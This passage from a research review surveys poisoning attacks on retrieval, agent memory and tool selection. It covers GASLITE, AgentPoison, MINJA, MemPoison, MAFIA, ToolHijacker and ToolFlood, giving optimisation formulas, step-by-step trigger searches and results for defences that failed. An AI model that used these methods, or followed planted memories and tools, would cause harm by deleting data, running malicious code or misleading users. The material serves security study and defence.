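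The more varied the queries, the harder it is for an attacker to match them all with one passage. If n query vectors are all at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√n with their average, or 0.32 for ten queries. An attacker can split the queries into groups and plant one passage per group, as Zhong and colleagues did, but a broad subject then needs many passages.

Finding words that land near the average is the hard part. GASLITE uses HotFlip's estimate with three changes:

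- It averages the gradient over 50 randomly altered copies of the text, which makes the estimate less dependent on the exact current wording.
- It replaces tokens at up to 20 positions per round and tests up to 128 promising candidates at each, where Zhong and colleagues replaced one token at a time.
- It discards any sequence of tokens that would change when someone saves it as text and the retriever splits that text into tokens again.

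Removing any one of these changes lowered the success rate by 5 to 16%. The last change matters because an attack that optimises tokens directly may produce a passage that the retriever splits into different tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this was the main reason Zhong and colleagues' method sometimes did worse than copying the query. With Contriever and a single known query, their method reached the top ten 49% of the time, compared with 96% for copying.

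### Results for known and unknown queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on nine retrievers, each searching the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. In these tests, they measured only ranking and did not use a language model.

| What the attacker knows | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for all 50 queries on all nine retrievers |
| The topic | 10 | Top ten for more than half of unseen queries, on average, with six of the nine retrievers |
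| A sample of queries on all subjects | 100 | Top ten for 5 to 20% of unseen queries with most retrievers |

The topic-level test covered eight topics, including Harry Potter. For each topic, the attacker received half of the MS MARCO queries on it and was tested on the other half. With ten planted passages, at least one reached the top 100 for nearly every test query on all nine retrievers. A top-100 rank isn't enough in a system that passes only five texts to its model, but it would make the passage a candidate in a system that reranks the top 100.

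When the targets were arbitrary queries, the attacker had a sample of 25,000 queries. Planted passages with queries copied into them never ranked in the top 100, and passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method reached the top ten for less than 6% of test queries.

A better search for words would not improve the topic-level results by much. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how well the attack would do if each planted passage had exactly the average embedding of its group of queries, even if no text has that embedding. GASLITE's real passages achieved most of this hypothetical success rate on every retriever. The main limit on the attack is how widely the queries are spread, which an attacker can address by planting more passages.

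GASLITE also worked when it had to compete with many genuine texts on the same subject. In a second test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and planted ten advertisements for it in the same document store, where about 115,000 passages already mentioned the iPhone or related terms. Ten copies of the advertisement without GASLITE's added tokens never reached the top ten for unseen questions about buying a phone. With the tokens, the invented brand appeared in the top ten for 76% of these questions, about as often as the iPhone.

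To see whether such passages also change answers, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked OpenWebUI, a popular program for chatting with a language model about one's own documents. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into it and inserted ten passages written for their MS MARCO test at random places in the first book. Each passage opened with a negative description of Harry Potter. OpenWebUI's default retriever, MiniLM, has public weights, so the white-box assumption was realistic. They could not control how the program split the books into chunks, and it often joined a planted passage to part of the novel.

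They then asked 20 questions about how people in the books see Harry. The program retrieved planted text for 65% of the questions, and 35% of GPT-4o-mini's answers turned negative, so only about half of the successful retrievals changed the answer. When they planted the negative description without the optimised tokens, the program retrieved it for 5% of the questions and no answer turned negative. The passages worked in a store and on questions they had not been optimised for, although 20 questions is a small sample and a change of tone is easier to cause than a specific false answer.

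### Making one text enough

CorruptRAG, by Zhang and colleagues, plants only one text, which has to outweigh four genuine passages. PoisonedRAG's five texts can leave the model no genuine evidence to compare them with. CorruptRAG's text contains no instruction to the model. It starts with a copy of the question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. It then names the correct answer, attributes it to many outdated sources, and claims that the latest data support the false answer. This exploits language models' tendency to favor newer information and explains in advance why the other passages contradict the planted text.

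In a second version, a language model rewrites these statements as a short connected passage, which helps with related questions. A model given the first version might answer "the 19th century" when asked which century it is, but "no" when asked whether we are living in the 19th century. The rewritten passage is meant to change both answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of CorruptRAG with Contriever and four OpenAI models, none newer than 2024. The attack produced the false answer for 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the version, the model and the question set, compared with 52% to 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG limited to one text per question. The retriever returned at least 97% of the planted texts for both attacks, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the model responds to them. When Zhang and colleagues moved the question to the end of the planted text, the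 retriever returned it just as often, but the first version's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 78%.

CorruptRAG's success rate also stayed about the same when the number of retrieved texts rose from 5 to 30, which gave the model more genuine evidence to read. PoisonedRAG, which plants five texts, became less effective once the model received more than five. Both attacks leave the victim's question visible in the planted text, and a filter that detects it cut their success rates below 12% in *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

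Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, have more opportunity to detect that one source disagrees with the rest. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to exploit this reasoning with a planted document that imitates how the target model opens, weighs evidence and reaches a conclusion, but arrives at a false answer. An attacking model, Kimi K2, drafts the document and revises it in up to three rounds. If the retriever missed the document, Kimi K2 makes it more relevant to the question. If the target model read the document but rejected it, Kimi K2 identifies the evidence the target relied on and adds an argument against it.

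Revising the documents with feedback raised the attack's success rate from 21–47% of questions to 52–80% across three reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5). Most of the gain came from making the documents more persuasive. For DeepSeek-R1 on MS MARCO, the share of documents retrieved rose from 73% to 90%, while the share of retrieved documents that misled the model rose from 48% to 74%. Multiplying the two final figures gives the overall success rate of 67%.

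Imitating the model's reasoning seems to contribute less than the feedback. On a small reasoning model, the unrevised documents succeeded for 56% of questions and a single PoisonedRAG text for 51%. On an ordinary model of the same size, PoisonedRAG did slightly better, at 58% against 53%. Song and colleagues used feedback only in their own attack, so their comparison doesn't show how much PoisonedRAG would gain from three rounds of revision. Their attacker can also see the target's reasoning, see the list of retrieved documents, and replace the planted document after each failure. Someone editing a public web page could rarely do all three.

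### Searching without gradients

The false claims used in the last section's attacks tend to resemble the question, but instructions to an agent usually don't. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues planted an instruction in 11 public document collections, and the retriever never returned it for an ordinary query. This problem didn't show up in many earlier studies of indirect prompt injection because the researchers put the instruction directly into the model's input.

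Their attack puts a short trigger, ten tokens by default, in front of the instruction. The attacker knows the query and can send texts to the embedding model and read the embeddings that come back, as any paying customer of a commercial service can. The weights and the store remain hidden. Without weights there is no gradient, so the attacker searches with the cross-entropy method, an older technique for finding good solutions by repeated sampling:

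1. Give every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each of the ten positions.
2. Draw 5,000 random triggers from these probabilities.
3. Put each trigger in front of the instruction and compute the cosine between the result and the query.
4. Keep the best fifth, and raise the probabilities of the tokens that occur in them.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 30 rounds in total.

The update in step 4 is

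new probability = 0.45 × old probability + 0.55 × share among the best fifth

A token that starts with almost no chance at some position but appears there in 10% of the best triggers has a probability of about 5.5% in the next round. After a few rounds, most samples consist of tokens that have already proved useful. The search takes 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per query with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

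With five to ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five for nearly every query on seven of the 11 collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it needed about 15 tokens to do so for more than 80% of queries. Copying the query succeeded only about 20% of the time on ArguAna, but this comparison is rather unfair because it allowed at most 20 tokens, and ArguAna queries are whole arguments that average 193 words.

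The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the query. The number of documents in the store made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured the match as the cosine similarity between the query and the fifth-ranked genuine document, which a planted text has to exceed. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, it averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed.

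For false claims, optimising a trigger had little advantage over copying. On Natural Questions, with one planted text and the same language model, both methods led the model to give the false answer to 58% of questions, although the optimised trigger needed only two tokens. Optimisation is useful when the planted text is not about the question's topic or has to be retrieved for many different questions.

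Chang and colleagues also attacked agents that search a real employee's emails from the Enron archive. They planted one email for each of ten common questions. The agents often reworded the question before searching, so in one task a planted email that copied the original question reached the top five results only 56% of the time. An email with an optimised trigger did so at least 98% of the time in every task.

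How often a retrieved email led to a successful attack varied widely. The most effective emails contained both the trigger and the question. In an attempt to make a single GPT-4o agent run malicious code, such an email ranked in the top five every time, but the agent ran the code in 2% of trials. Another email made the same agent send out a phishing link in 84% of trials. When several GPT-4o agents divided up the work, the malicious code ran in 80% of trials and stole the user's login keys. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code saw only a request from another agent it trusted, not the original email.

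The attack needs a separate trigger for each query, and the attacker has to know or guess which embedding model the victim uses. Chang and colleagues did not test it on hybrid retrieval or rerankers, where high cosine similarity to the query may not be enough to get the planted text to the language model.

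## Attacks through an agent's stored memories and tool lists

The planted emails in Chang and colleagues' tests contained instructions, which a model can refuse. A planted memory doesn't need instructions, because the model tends to imitate the past tasks in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

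A planted memory only has to show the agent an action to copy, whereas an attack on question answering such as PoisonedRAG has to make a false claim more convincing than the genuine passages retrieved with it. The damage from a planted memory is also harder to reverse. A user can check a wrong answer against another source, but an agent may delete a record or stop a car before anyone checks its decision.

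Agents also have more steps between retrieval and result, and an attack can fail at any of them. In the driving agent that AgentPoison attacks, a language model first chooses the most relevant of the retrieved experiences. After the agent decides on an action, a separately trained model plans the car's path.

### How AgentPoison finds its trigger

AgentPoison plants records in an agent's memory, each containing an ordinary query with a trigger added. It looks for a trigger that moves any query containing it into a part of the embedding space that has no ordinary records. The planted records are then the nearest to that query, even in a large memory. Queries without the trigger stay among the ordinary records, so the agent seems to work normally.

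Chen and colleagues express this idea as four losses, which are quantities the search is meant to keep low. Below, t is the trigger, q₁ to qₙ are sample queries, q ⊕ t is a query with the trigger inserted, and E is the encoder.

The uniqueness loss measures how far queries with the trigger are from ordinary ones. The attacker groups the ordinary stored queries into m clusters with centres c₁ to cₘ and computes

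L_uni = −(1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ |E(qⱼ ⊕ t) − cᵢ|

The minus sign makes the loss fall as distance grows. The formula uses straight-line distance, while the retriever ranks by cosine similarity. For embeddings of length one, the two give the same ranking, since |a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

The compactness loss measures how far queries with the trigger are from one another:

L_cpt = (1/n) Σⱼ |E(qⱼ ⊕ t) − Ē|

Here Ē is the average embedding of the sample queries that contain the trigger. Without this loss, the trigger could push different queries in different directions, and a new query might end up far from every planted record.

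The target loss uses the probability that the language model chooses the attacker's action a* once it has the query and the retrieved records:

L_tar = −(1/n) Σⱼ p(a* | qⱼ ⊕ t, retrieved records)

If the attacker cannot read the model's probabilities, the share of trials in which the model chooses a* can replace them.

The coherence loss is low when the query still reads naturally with the trigger in it. A small language model, GPT-2, scores each of the query's T tokens wᵢ given the ones before it:

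L_coh = −(1/T) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The search minimises L_uni + λ L_cpt, where λ sets the relative weight of compactness, and tries to keep the other two losses below fixed limits. It starts with several short strings that a language model has written to suit the agent's task. In each round it picks a random position in a string and uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to find 500 promising replacement tokens. It then samples 100 of these, favouring those that read naturally, and drops any that make the target action less likely and leave the target loss above its limit. The best remaining strings go into the next round.

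The planted record also needs a solution for the model to copy. For the question-answering and health-records agents, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct solution with a harmful one. For the driving agent, they added only the trigger to genuine experiences in which stopping was the right decision. Each of these decisions would look correct to an inspector, but together the records suggest to the model that the trigger means "stop".

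### AgentPoison's results

The table shows the three set-ups, with results for GPT-3.5 as the language model and a contrastively trained retriever.

| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 23,000 experiences | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 700 experiences |
| Planted items | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Trigger length | 6 tokens | 5 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Attacker's aim | Sudden stop | Wrong or unhelpful answer | Deletion of patient data |
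| Retrieval success | 80.0% | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Benign accuracy, before and after poisoning | 91.6%, 91.1% | 66.7%, 65.7% | 73.0%, 72.9% |

The health-records agent originally had only four experiences in its memory. Nearly every attack that Chen and colleagues tried worked on a memory that small, so they added 700 records from successful tasks to make the test harder.

They ran each agent with two language models and two retrievers. On average, the agents retrieved only planted items for 81.2% of queries with the trigger. The agents chose the target action after 59.4% of those retrievals, and 62.6% of all test queries ended in the harm the attacker wanted.

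The reported average loss of benign accuracy was 0.74%. Individual results ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.3. Much of this variation could be chance, because each agent was tested on only 100 to 250 queries. Zhong and colleagues' corpus poisoning method achieved almost the same retrieval success (96.9%) on the health-records agent in the table, but it lowered benign accuracy by about five points.

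Chen and colleagues also removed one loss at a time. Each cell gives retrieval success, then benign accuracy.

| Loss removed | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0%, 91.1% | 65.5%, 65.7% | 98.9%, 72.9% |
| Uniqueness | 57.4%, 87.8% | 25.5%, 57.1% | 65.6%, 65.6% |
| Compactness | 63.0%, 90.1% | 38.6%, 62.8% | 82.0%, 72.5% |
| Target action | 81.3%, 91.3% | 57.1%, 62.0% | 90.2%, 75.4% |
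| Coherence | 83.5%, 91.5% | 67.7%, 67.1% | 95.4%, 77.0% |

Uniqueness matters most. In Chen and colleagues' own figures, removing uniqueness lowers benign accuracy more than removing compactness does on all three agents, although they write that benign accuracy depends more on compactness.

The target loss contributes little. Without it, the share of successful retrievals that led to the target action fell by one to seven points, and on the health-records agent the end-to-end success rate rose from 58% to 84%. The planted examples probably account for most of the influence on the model's action, regardless of the trigger's wording. The coherence loss slightly lowers retrieval success on two of the agents, but it makes the query look less suspicious. On the driving agent, removing it more than doubled the query's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

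Small changes to the trigger can weaken the attack. Adding three random letters to the trigger in the query cut retrieval success on the driving agent from 80% to 47%, perhaps because the letters change how the encoder splits the text into tokens. Adding a word made almost no difference. When a language model rephrased the entire query as a defence, retrieval success on the health-records agent fell from 99% to 34%, but the same defence did not help the question-answering agent.

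### Planting memories through ordinary queries

Unlike AgentPoison, MINJA needs neither direct write access nor a trigger, because the agent itself writes the malicious records.

Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. An ordinary question about A would produce a correct record, so the attacker adds a note to the question claiming that A's data are now stored under B. If the agent accepts the note, it starts its reasoning by repeating the claim, looks up B, and saves the exchange as a past task. Dong and colleagues call the note an indication prompt and the agent's opening claim a bridging step.

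This record's query still contains the note, so the victim's plain question may not retrieve it. The attacker therefore repeats the query, each time cutting more from the end of the note, a method Dong and colleagues call progressive shortening. Each time, the agent retrieves the earlier malicious record as an example and reproduces its reasoning with less prompting. After four or five cuts the note is gone, and the memory contains an ordinary question about A followed by reasoning about B.

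Researchers tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a health-records agent with two hospital databases, and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions. For each pair of victim and target, the attacker used 10 or 15 different questions, mixed with 30 to 50 ordinary queries from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victim's later queries led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% for swapped patients in one hospital database to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

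Getting a record into memory is thus easier than having it retrieved and followed. The gap widened in some tests as other users added records. On one hospital database, the patient-swap attack succeeded 69% of the time with 25 ordinary queries, but only 31% with 100. Questions in that database are short and similar across patients, so ordinary records compete closely with malicious ones for retrieval. On the other hospital database and the shopping agent, success stayed above 80%.

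The attack also depends on which exchanges the agent saves. The health-records and multiple-choice agents save every exchange, since their users often cannot tell whether an answer is right. The shopping agent saves only purchases that the user approves, but this approval step did not stop the attack in these tests.

Dong and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to flag malicious queries. An instruction written for this trick caught 131 of 135 attacks on one hospital database and none on the shopping agent. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 53 of 135 on the shopping agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital database. An operator would need to know roughly what the attack looks like for this defence to be of much use.

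### Memories that the agent rewrites

MINJA and AgentPoison both rely on the agent storing a record more or less as written. Many newer memory systems instead have a language model pick out the facts worth keeping, split them into separate entries and reword them. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) found that both attacks mostly failed against three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0.

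AgentPoison can fail if the memory system discards the trigger as noise, stores it separately from the malicious content, or rewords it so that it no longer matches the trigger in a later query. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, and the system may keep only part of it.

MemPoison addresses these problems in turn. The attacker writes a sentence in which the trigger and the malicious content depend on each other, so that the system is likely to store them as one fact. The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models usually copy names unchanged when they summarise. A separate model trained to recognise names scores how closely each candidate trigger resembles one.

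Two further losses control retrieval, and both are close relatives of AgentPoison's. One pulls texts with the trigger together, like the compactness loss. The other pushes them away from the m centres of ordinary memories, but only up to a margin δ:

L_iso = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, δ − |E(xⱼ) − cᵢ|)

Here x₁ to xₙ are sample texts with the trigger. If δ is 1, a text at distance 0.6 from a centre adds 0.4 to the sum, and a text at distance 1.5 adds nothing. Once a text is δ away from a centre, moving it further does not reduce the sum. In each round, the search uses the name score to propose replacement tokens and the two retrieval losses to choose between them.

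Wang and colleagues gave personal, medical and financial agents 2,000 ordinary memories each. By default, they used a single message to plant one malicious memory. The table gives the range of end-to-end success rates across the three agents.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
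| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older attacks. AgentPoison was built for direct write access, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to work through conversation, and MINJA normally plants a series of related records. But AgentPoison loses nearly all its success when the same adapted attack moves from storage that keeps records unchanged to LangMem or Mem0, so the adaptation alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

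When Wang and colleagues left out the linking sentence and placed the same optimised trigger next to the malicious content, Mem0 still stored both about half the time, but the attack never succeeded. Without the name-like form, success fell from 94% to 36% on the medical agent, but only from 95% to 68% on the personal agent. The best triggers were three tokens long, because memory systems more often reworded longer ones and single tokens were not distinctive enough.

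MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time when a language model paraphrased both the memories and the queries, while AgentPoison's success rate fell to zero. The paraphraser tends to preserve names for the same reason the memory system does, so an extra round of rewriting adds little protection.

The language model managing the memory made more difference. Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source agent with long-term memory, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models tested, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. It had succeeded 88% of the time in an earlier test where Claude Opus 4.6 only wrote answers from memories that another system had saved. In Hermes, the same model also decided what to save, and it usually left out the harmful recommendation.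 A cautious model may therefore give more protection by controlling what enters the memory than by reading what is already there.

### Large and audited memories

An operator can also put a separate auditor in front of the memory. In *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini inspects each query and blocks any that look like an attack. The memories are also large, with 5,842 ordinary records for the health-records agent and 2,000 each for a shopping agent and a data science agent. The attacker has the same access and aim as MINJA's.

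MINJA's notes are easy for an auditor to spot because they contain instructions to the agent. MAFIA's queries instead contain a remark that presents the substitution as a fact about the data. The remark is short, so the query's embedding also stays close to that of the victim's likely question.

In the other half of the method, the attacker chooses where to place the records. The attacker sends 300 harmless-looking queries, each asking the agent to show the past questions it retrieved as examples. The answers show roughly what users ask about. The attacker groups these questions by similarity and takes the most central question from each group, starting with the largest group and cycling through the groups until there are enough questions for the planned number of attacks. The attacker then bases one malicious query on each chosen question.

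The attacker then sends these queries in the opposite order, starting with the smallest group. A small group has fewer ordinary records to compete with the malicious ones, so the agent is more likely to retrieve the early malicious records as examples and follow them when it handles the later queries. In a test on three pairs of patients, this order raised the average success rate from 60% to 75%.

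Each row of the next table compares MAFIA with MINJA over nine victim-target pairs. Both attacks could use 90 malicious queries for each pair of patients and 30 for each pair of any other kind.

| What the attacker swaps | MINJA, no audit | MINJA, audit | MAFIA, no audit | MAFIA, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60% | 8% | 75% | 75% |
| Drugs | 66% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| Products in a shop | 9% | 0% | 59% | 57% |
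| Models in data science code | 30% | 15% | 64% | 63% |

The auditor flagged 68% to 83% of MINJA's attacks but at most 7% of MAFIA's. MINJA failed almost completely even though the auditor missed some of its queries, probably because each shortened query needs the earlier malicious records as examples.

Other detectors did no better in practice. None caught many of MAFIA's malicious records without also flagging large numbers of harmless ones, and those that rarely flagged harmless records caught at most 3%. A defence that compares retrieved memories with one another caught 76% of the malicious records the agent retrieved, but its false alarm rate was 45%.

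Blocking the probing stage would not be enough to stop the attack. For one pair of patients, the full attack succeeded 74% of the time, and a version without probing or the selection of central questions still succeeded 58% of the time. Probing seems the easiest stage to block, since an operator could stop the agent from repeating other users' questions, and repeating them is a privacy problem in any case.

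MAFIA's attacker also needs more writes than MemPoison's. Ninety malicious records make up about 1.5% of the health-records memory, and limiting how many records one user can add would make the attack harder. Chen, Gao and colleagues did not test memory systems that rewrite what they store. The factual remark might survive a system such as Mem0, but it is not designed to withstand rewording, as MemPoison's name-like trigger is.

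### Attacks on tool selection

An attacker who publishes a tool must get the retriever to return the tool's description and the language model to choose that tool over the others on the list. These two conditions correspond to those in PoisonedRAG. If both are met, the agent will run the attacker's tool and may pass it the user's data, which gives the attacker more than a wrong answer would.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, introduced ToolHijacker, an attack that plants a single tool for one task, such as checking the weather. The attacker cannot see the other tools, the retriever or the language model, and does not know how users will word their requests. The attacker therefore builds a substitute system with invented requests and tools, and uses it to tune the planted tool's description.

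The description has two parts. A language model writes the first by summarising what a tool would have to do to handle five sample requests, which produces text similar to other requests for the same task. An attacking model writes the second by trying variations of a persuasive passage on the substitute system and keeping those that most often make that system's model choose the tool. A second version of the attack uses gradients for both parts.

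With one planted tool among 9,650 genuine ones, the retriever returned it in the top five for 95% of requests, or 97% when the attack used gradients. Across eight language models, none newer than 2024, the agent chose the planted tool for 70% to 96% of requests. On one task, Shi and colleagues tested each part of the tool's description separately, using the attack without gradients. With only the first part, the retriever always returned the tool, but the model chose it just 5% of the time. With only the second part, the tool reached the top five for 65% of requests and the model chose it for 63%, which was almost every time the retriever returned it.

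Retrieval is a bigger obstacle for attacks that were not designed to get past it. *Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Earlier tests of malicious skills assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill. When the skill first had to outrank about 2,000 harmless ones, the success rates of existing attacks fell by 87–97%. A harmless skill ranked first for every task it suited, but only about 11% of the time after malicious instructions were added to it.

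Their own attack, CORSA, has a language model rewrite the skill's name, description and instructions in two stages. The first stage rewards the model only when the skill ranks first. The second rewards it when the skill ranks first and the agent then runs the malicious script. Although CORSA's attacker can see the retriever's scores and ToolHijacker's cannot, CORSA only somewhat more than doubled the 11%, leaving it far below ToolHijacker's retrieval rates.

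Najjar and colleagues set a harder test, which probably explains most of the gap. ToolHijacker needed only to reach the top five for one task worded in different ways. Najjar and colleagues counted only first place and wanted one skill to capture a whole group of related tasks, typically 3 to 13. Covering a group of tasks is harder for the same reason that broad topics are harder for GASLITE.

An attacker can also plant enough tools to fill the entire list. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, point out that the agent then has no genuine tool to choose, however careful its language model is. Their attacker has a language model write 10,000 candidate names and descriptions, each batch based on 20 sample requests, and then selects the most useful ones. If N(q) is the number of selected tools close to request q, the aim is to maximise

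Σ min(k, N(q)), summed over the sample requests

With k = 5, only the first five tools close to the same request add to the total, so further tools are selected for requests not yet covered. A tool is close to a request if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, measured with a substitute embedding model if the attacker does not know the real one.

In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, the attack planted 145 on average, or 1.2%. Planted tools filled the top five results for 91% of new requests, and the agent chose a planted tool for about 95%. These tools target only one kind of task, and each additional kind would need its own set. The attack can also succeed without filling the top five. When only five tools were planted, they took all five places for 31% of requests, but the agent chose one of them for 64%.

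Jawad and Brunel tried several defences on a version with 100 planted tools. A filter for prompt injection made no difference, because the descriptions contain no instructions. The most effective defence allowed each publisher at most two tools in the top five, which guaranteed some genuine choices and cut the attack's success from 85% to 41%. An attacker with several accounts could get around this limit. In the open catalogues that Jawad and Brunel describe, a free GitHub account or a cheap domain name is enough to publish.

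## How attack success is measured

Researchers measure attack success at different points between the search and the final harm, often under the same name, so two published rates are comparable only if their definitions match. In Jawad and Brunel's test with five planted tools, for example, the agent chose a planted tool about twice as often as the planted tools filled all of the top five results. Either rate could appear in an abstract as the attack's success rate.

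### Counting planted texts in the results

Most studies first check what the retriever returned. Ben-Tov and Sharif count a query as a success if at least one planted text is in the top k. So do Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, who ran one attack on 432 configurations of a question-answering system. Chen and colleagues are stricter in their tests of AgentPoison and require every text in the top k to be a planted one. With R(q, D ∪ P) again standing for the k retrieved texts and P for the planted ones, the two conditions are

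at least one: R(q, D ∪ P) ∩ P ≠ ∅

all: R(q, D ∪ P) ⊆ P

Zhang and colleagues use the F1 score in their benchmark. It combines precision, the share of retrieved texts that are planted, with recall, the share of the planted texts for that query that the retriever returned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an attacker plants five texts for each of three queries and the agent retrieves five texts per query. The retriever returns all five planted texts for the first query, two for the second and none for the third.

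| Measure | Result in this example | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planted text | 67% | Ben-Tov and Sharif, Pereira and colleagues |
| Only planted texts | 33% | Chen and colleagues |
| Average F1 | 47% | Zhang and colleagues |

F1 penalises attacks that need only one text. If the attacker plants a single text and it ranks first among five retrieved texts, recall is 100% but precision is 20%, so F1 is 33%.

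The measures also change differently as k increases. Because the top five results include the top two, a larger k can only increase the share of queries with at least one planted text and only reduce the share with nothing but planted texts. Two researchers could therefore study the same rankings and reach opposite conclusions about whether retrieving more results helps the attacker.

The appropriate count depends on how the agent uses the retrieved texts. Chen and colleagues chose the strict count because the driving agent acts on only one of the retrieved experiences, which might be genuine. They also considered a defence that makes the model answer from each text separately and then combines the answers. By contrast, an attack that places an instruction in an email may work even if that email is the only malicious text retrieved.

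Chen and colleagues do not seem to apply the strict count throughout. Their formula for the attack's aim requires at least one planted record to be retrieved, and they report 62.0% average retrieval success with a single planted record in the store. One planted record cannot fill a list of several retrieved records, so that figure must come from a looser count or from an agent that retrieved only one record.

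### From retrieval to harm

Chen and colleagues report two further rates. The action rate is the share of successful retrievals after which the agent chooses the attacker's action. The end-to-end rate is the share of all test queries that end in the harm the attacker wanted. If harm could come only from a fully planted list of results, and if the target action always caused it, then

end-to-end rate = retrieval rate × action rate

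For the driving agent with GPT-3.5 and a contrastively trained retriever, this gives 80.0% × 68.5% = 54.8%, close to the reported 56.8%. The match is less reassuring in the other set-ups. All results in the table use the contrastive retriever, and the last column shows the share of ordinary queries that the agent got wrong before any attack.

| Agent and language model | Retrieval rate | Action rate | Product | Reported end-to-end rate | Ordinary errors |
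|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% | 8.4% |
| Driving, LLaMA3 | 78.0% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 16.4% |
| Question answering, GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 73.6% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 33.3% |
| Question answering, LLaMA3 | 58.4% | 22.5% | 13.1% | 72.3% | 52.5% |
| Health records, GPT-3.5 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Health records, LLaMA3 | 100.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 65.6% | 62.3% |

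On the driving agent, the target action is a sudden stop. Chen and colleagues count harm when the planned path deviates too far from the correct one over the next three seconds:

(1/T) ∫ |planned(s) − correct(s)|² ds > τ

Here T is three seconds and τ is a fixed threshold. The LLaMA3 agent's end-to-end rate is well below the product because some stops don't exceed the threshold. The path can also deviate when only some of the retrieved records are planted or when the agent makes an ordinary mistake, and these deviations raise the end-to-end rate. With GPT-3.5, the two effects roughly cancel.

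They do not cancel for GCG, a jailbreaking method that Chen and colleagues adapted as a baseline. Their version searches for a trigger that makes the model choose the target action and does not try to influence retrieval. On the same driving agent, the product of GCG's two rates is 18.5% × 76.1% = 14.1%, but its end-to-end rate is 37.8%. So AgentPoison filled the results more than four times as often as GCG but caused harm only one and a half times as often.

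The question-answering results are the hardest to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the target action is a set phrase in the agent's reasoning that mentions the trigger, and the harm is any wrong or unhelpful final answer, such as "I don't know". An ordinary mistake therefore counts as a successful attack. With LLaMA3, the agent answered 47.5% of questions correctly without any attack, so an attack that had no effect could have scored about 52.5%.

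AgentPoison's 72.3% success rate is 19.8 points above the agent's 52.5% error rate without an attack. If the agent still made all its ordinary mistakes, the attack turned 42% of the answers that would have been correct into wrong ones (19.8 out of 47.5). The same calculation gives 25% for GCG, which has a success rate of 64.4%. The two success rates differ by 7.9 points, or about 18 of the 229 test questions.

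Even those 19.8 points may not all come from the planted texts. For only about 13% of questions, the retrieved texts were all planted and the model produced the set phrase. The model may have copied wrong answers without the phrase, but the trigger's odd words may also have confused it. Researchers could separate these causes by asking the questions with the trigger before planting any texts in the store.

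Other studies guard against this problem better. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system gives a particular false answer, and they choose questions for which the unattacked system does not give that answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif asked their 20 Harry Potter questions both before and after poisoning the books. None of the answers was negative before the poisoning and 35% were negative after it, so 35% is a fair estimate of the attack's effect.

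For the health-records agent, the target action is to announce the deletion of a patient's data, while the harm is a delete command in the code it writes. With GPT-3.5, the agent nearly always announced the deletion but often did not write the command. With LLaMA3, it wrote the command far more often than it made the announcement. Ordinary errors are unlikely to explain these commands, since answering a question about a patient does not require deleting anything. LLaMA3 may have copied the command from the planted examples and skipped the announcement. If so, the action rate measures how faithfully a model repeats a phrase and is a poor measure of harm.

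The action rate excludes failed retrievals, so it can also be based on very few cases. With GPT-3.5, GCG filled the health-records agent's results for 9.4% of queries. Its action rate of 81.3% is therefore based on about nine queries out of 100, while AgentPoison's action rate of 97.9% is based on nearly all 100.

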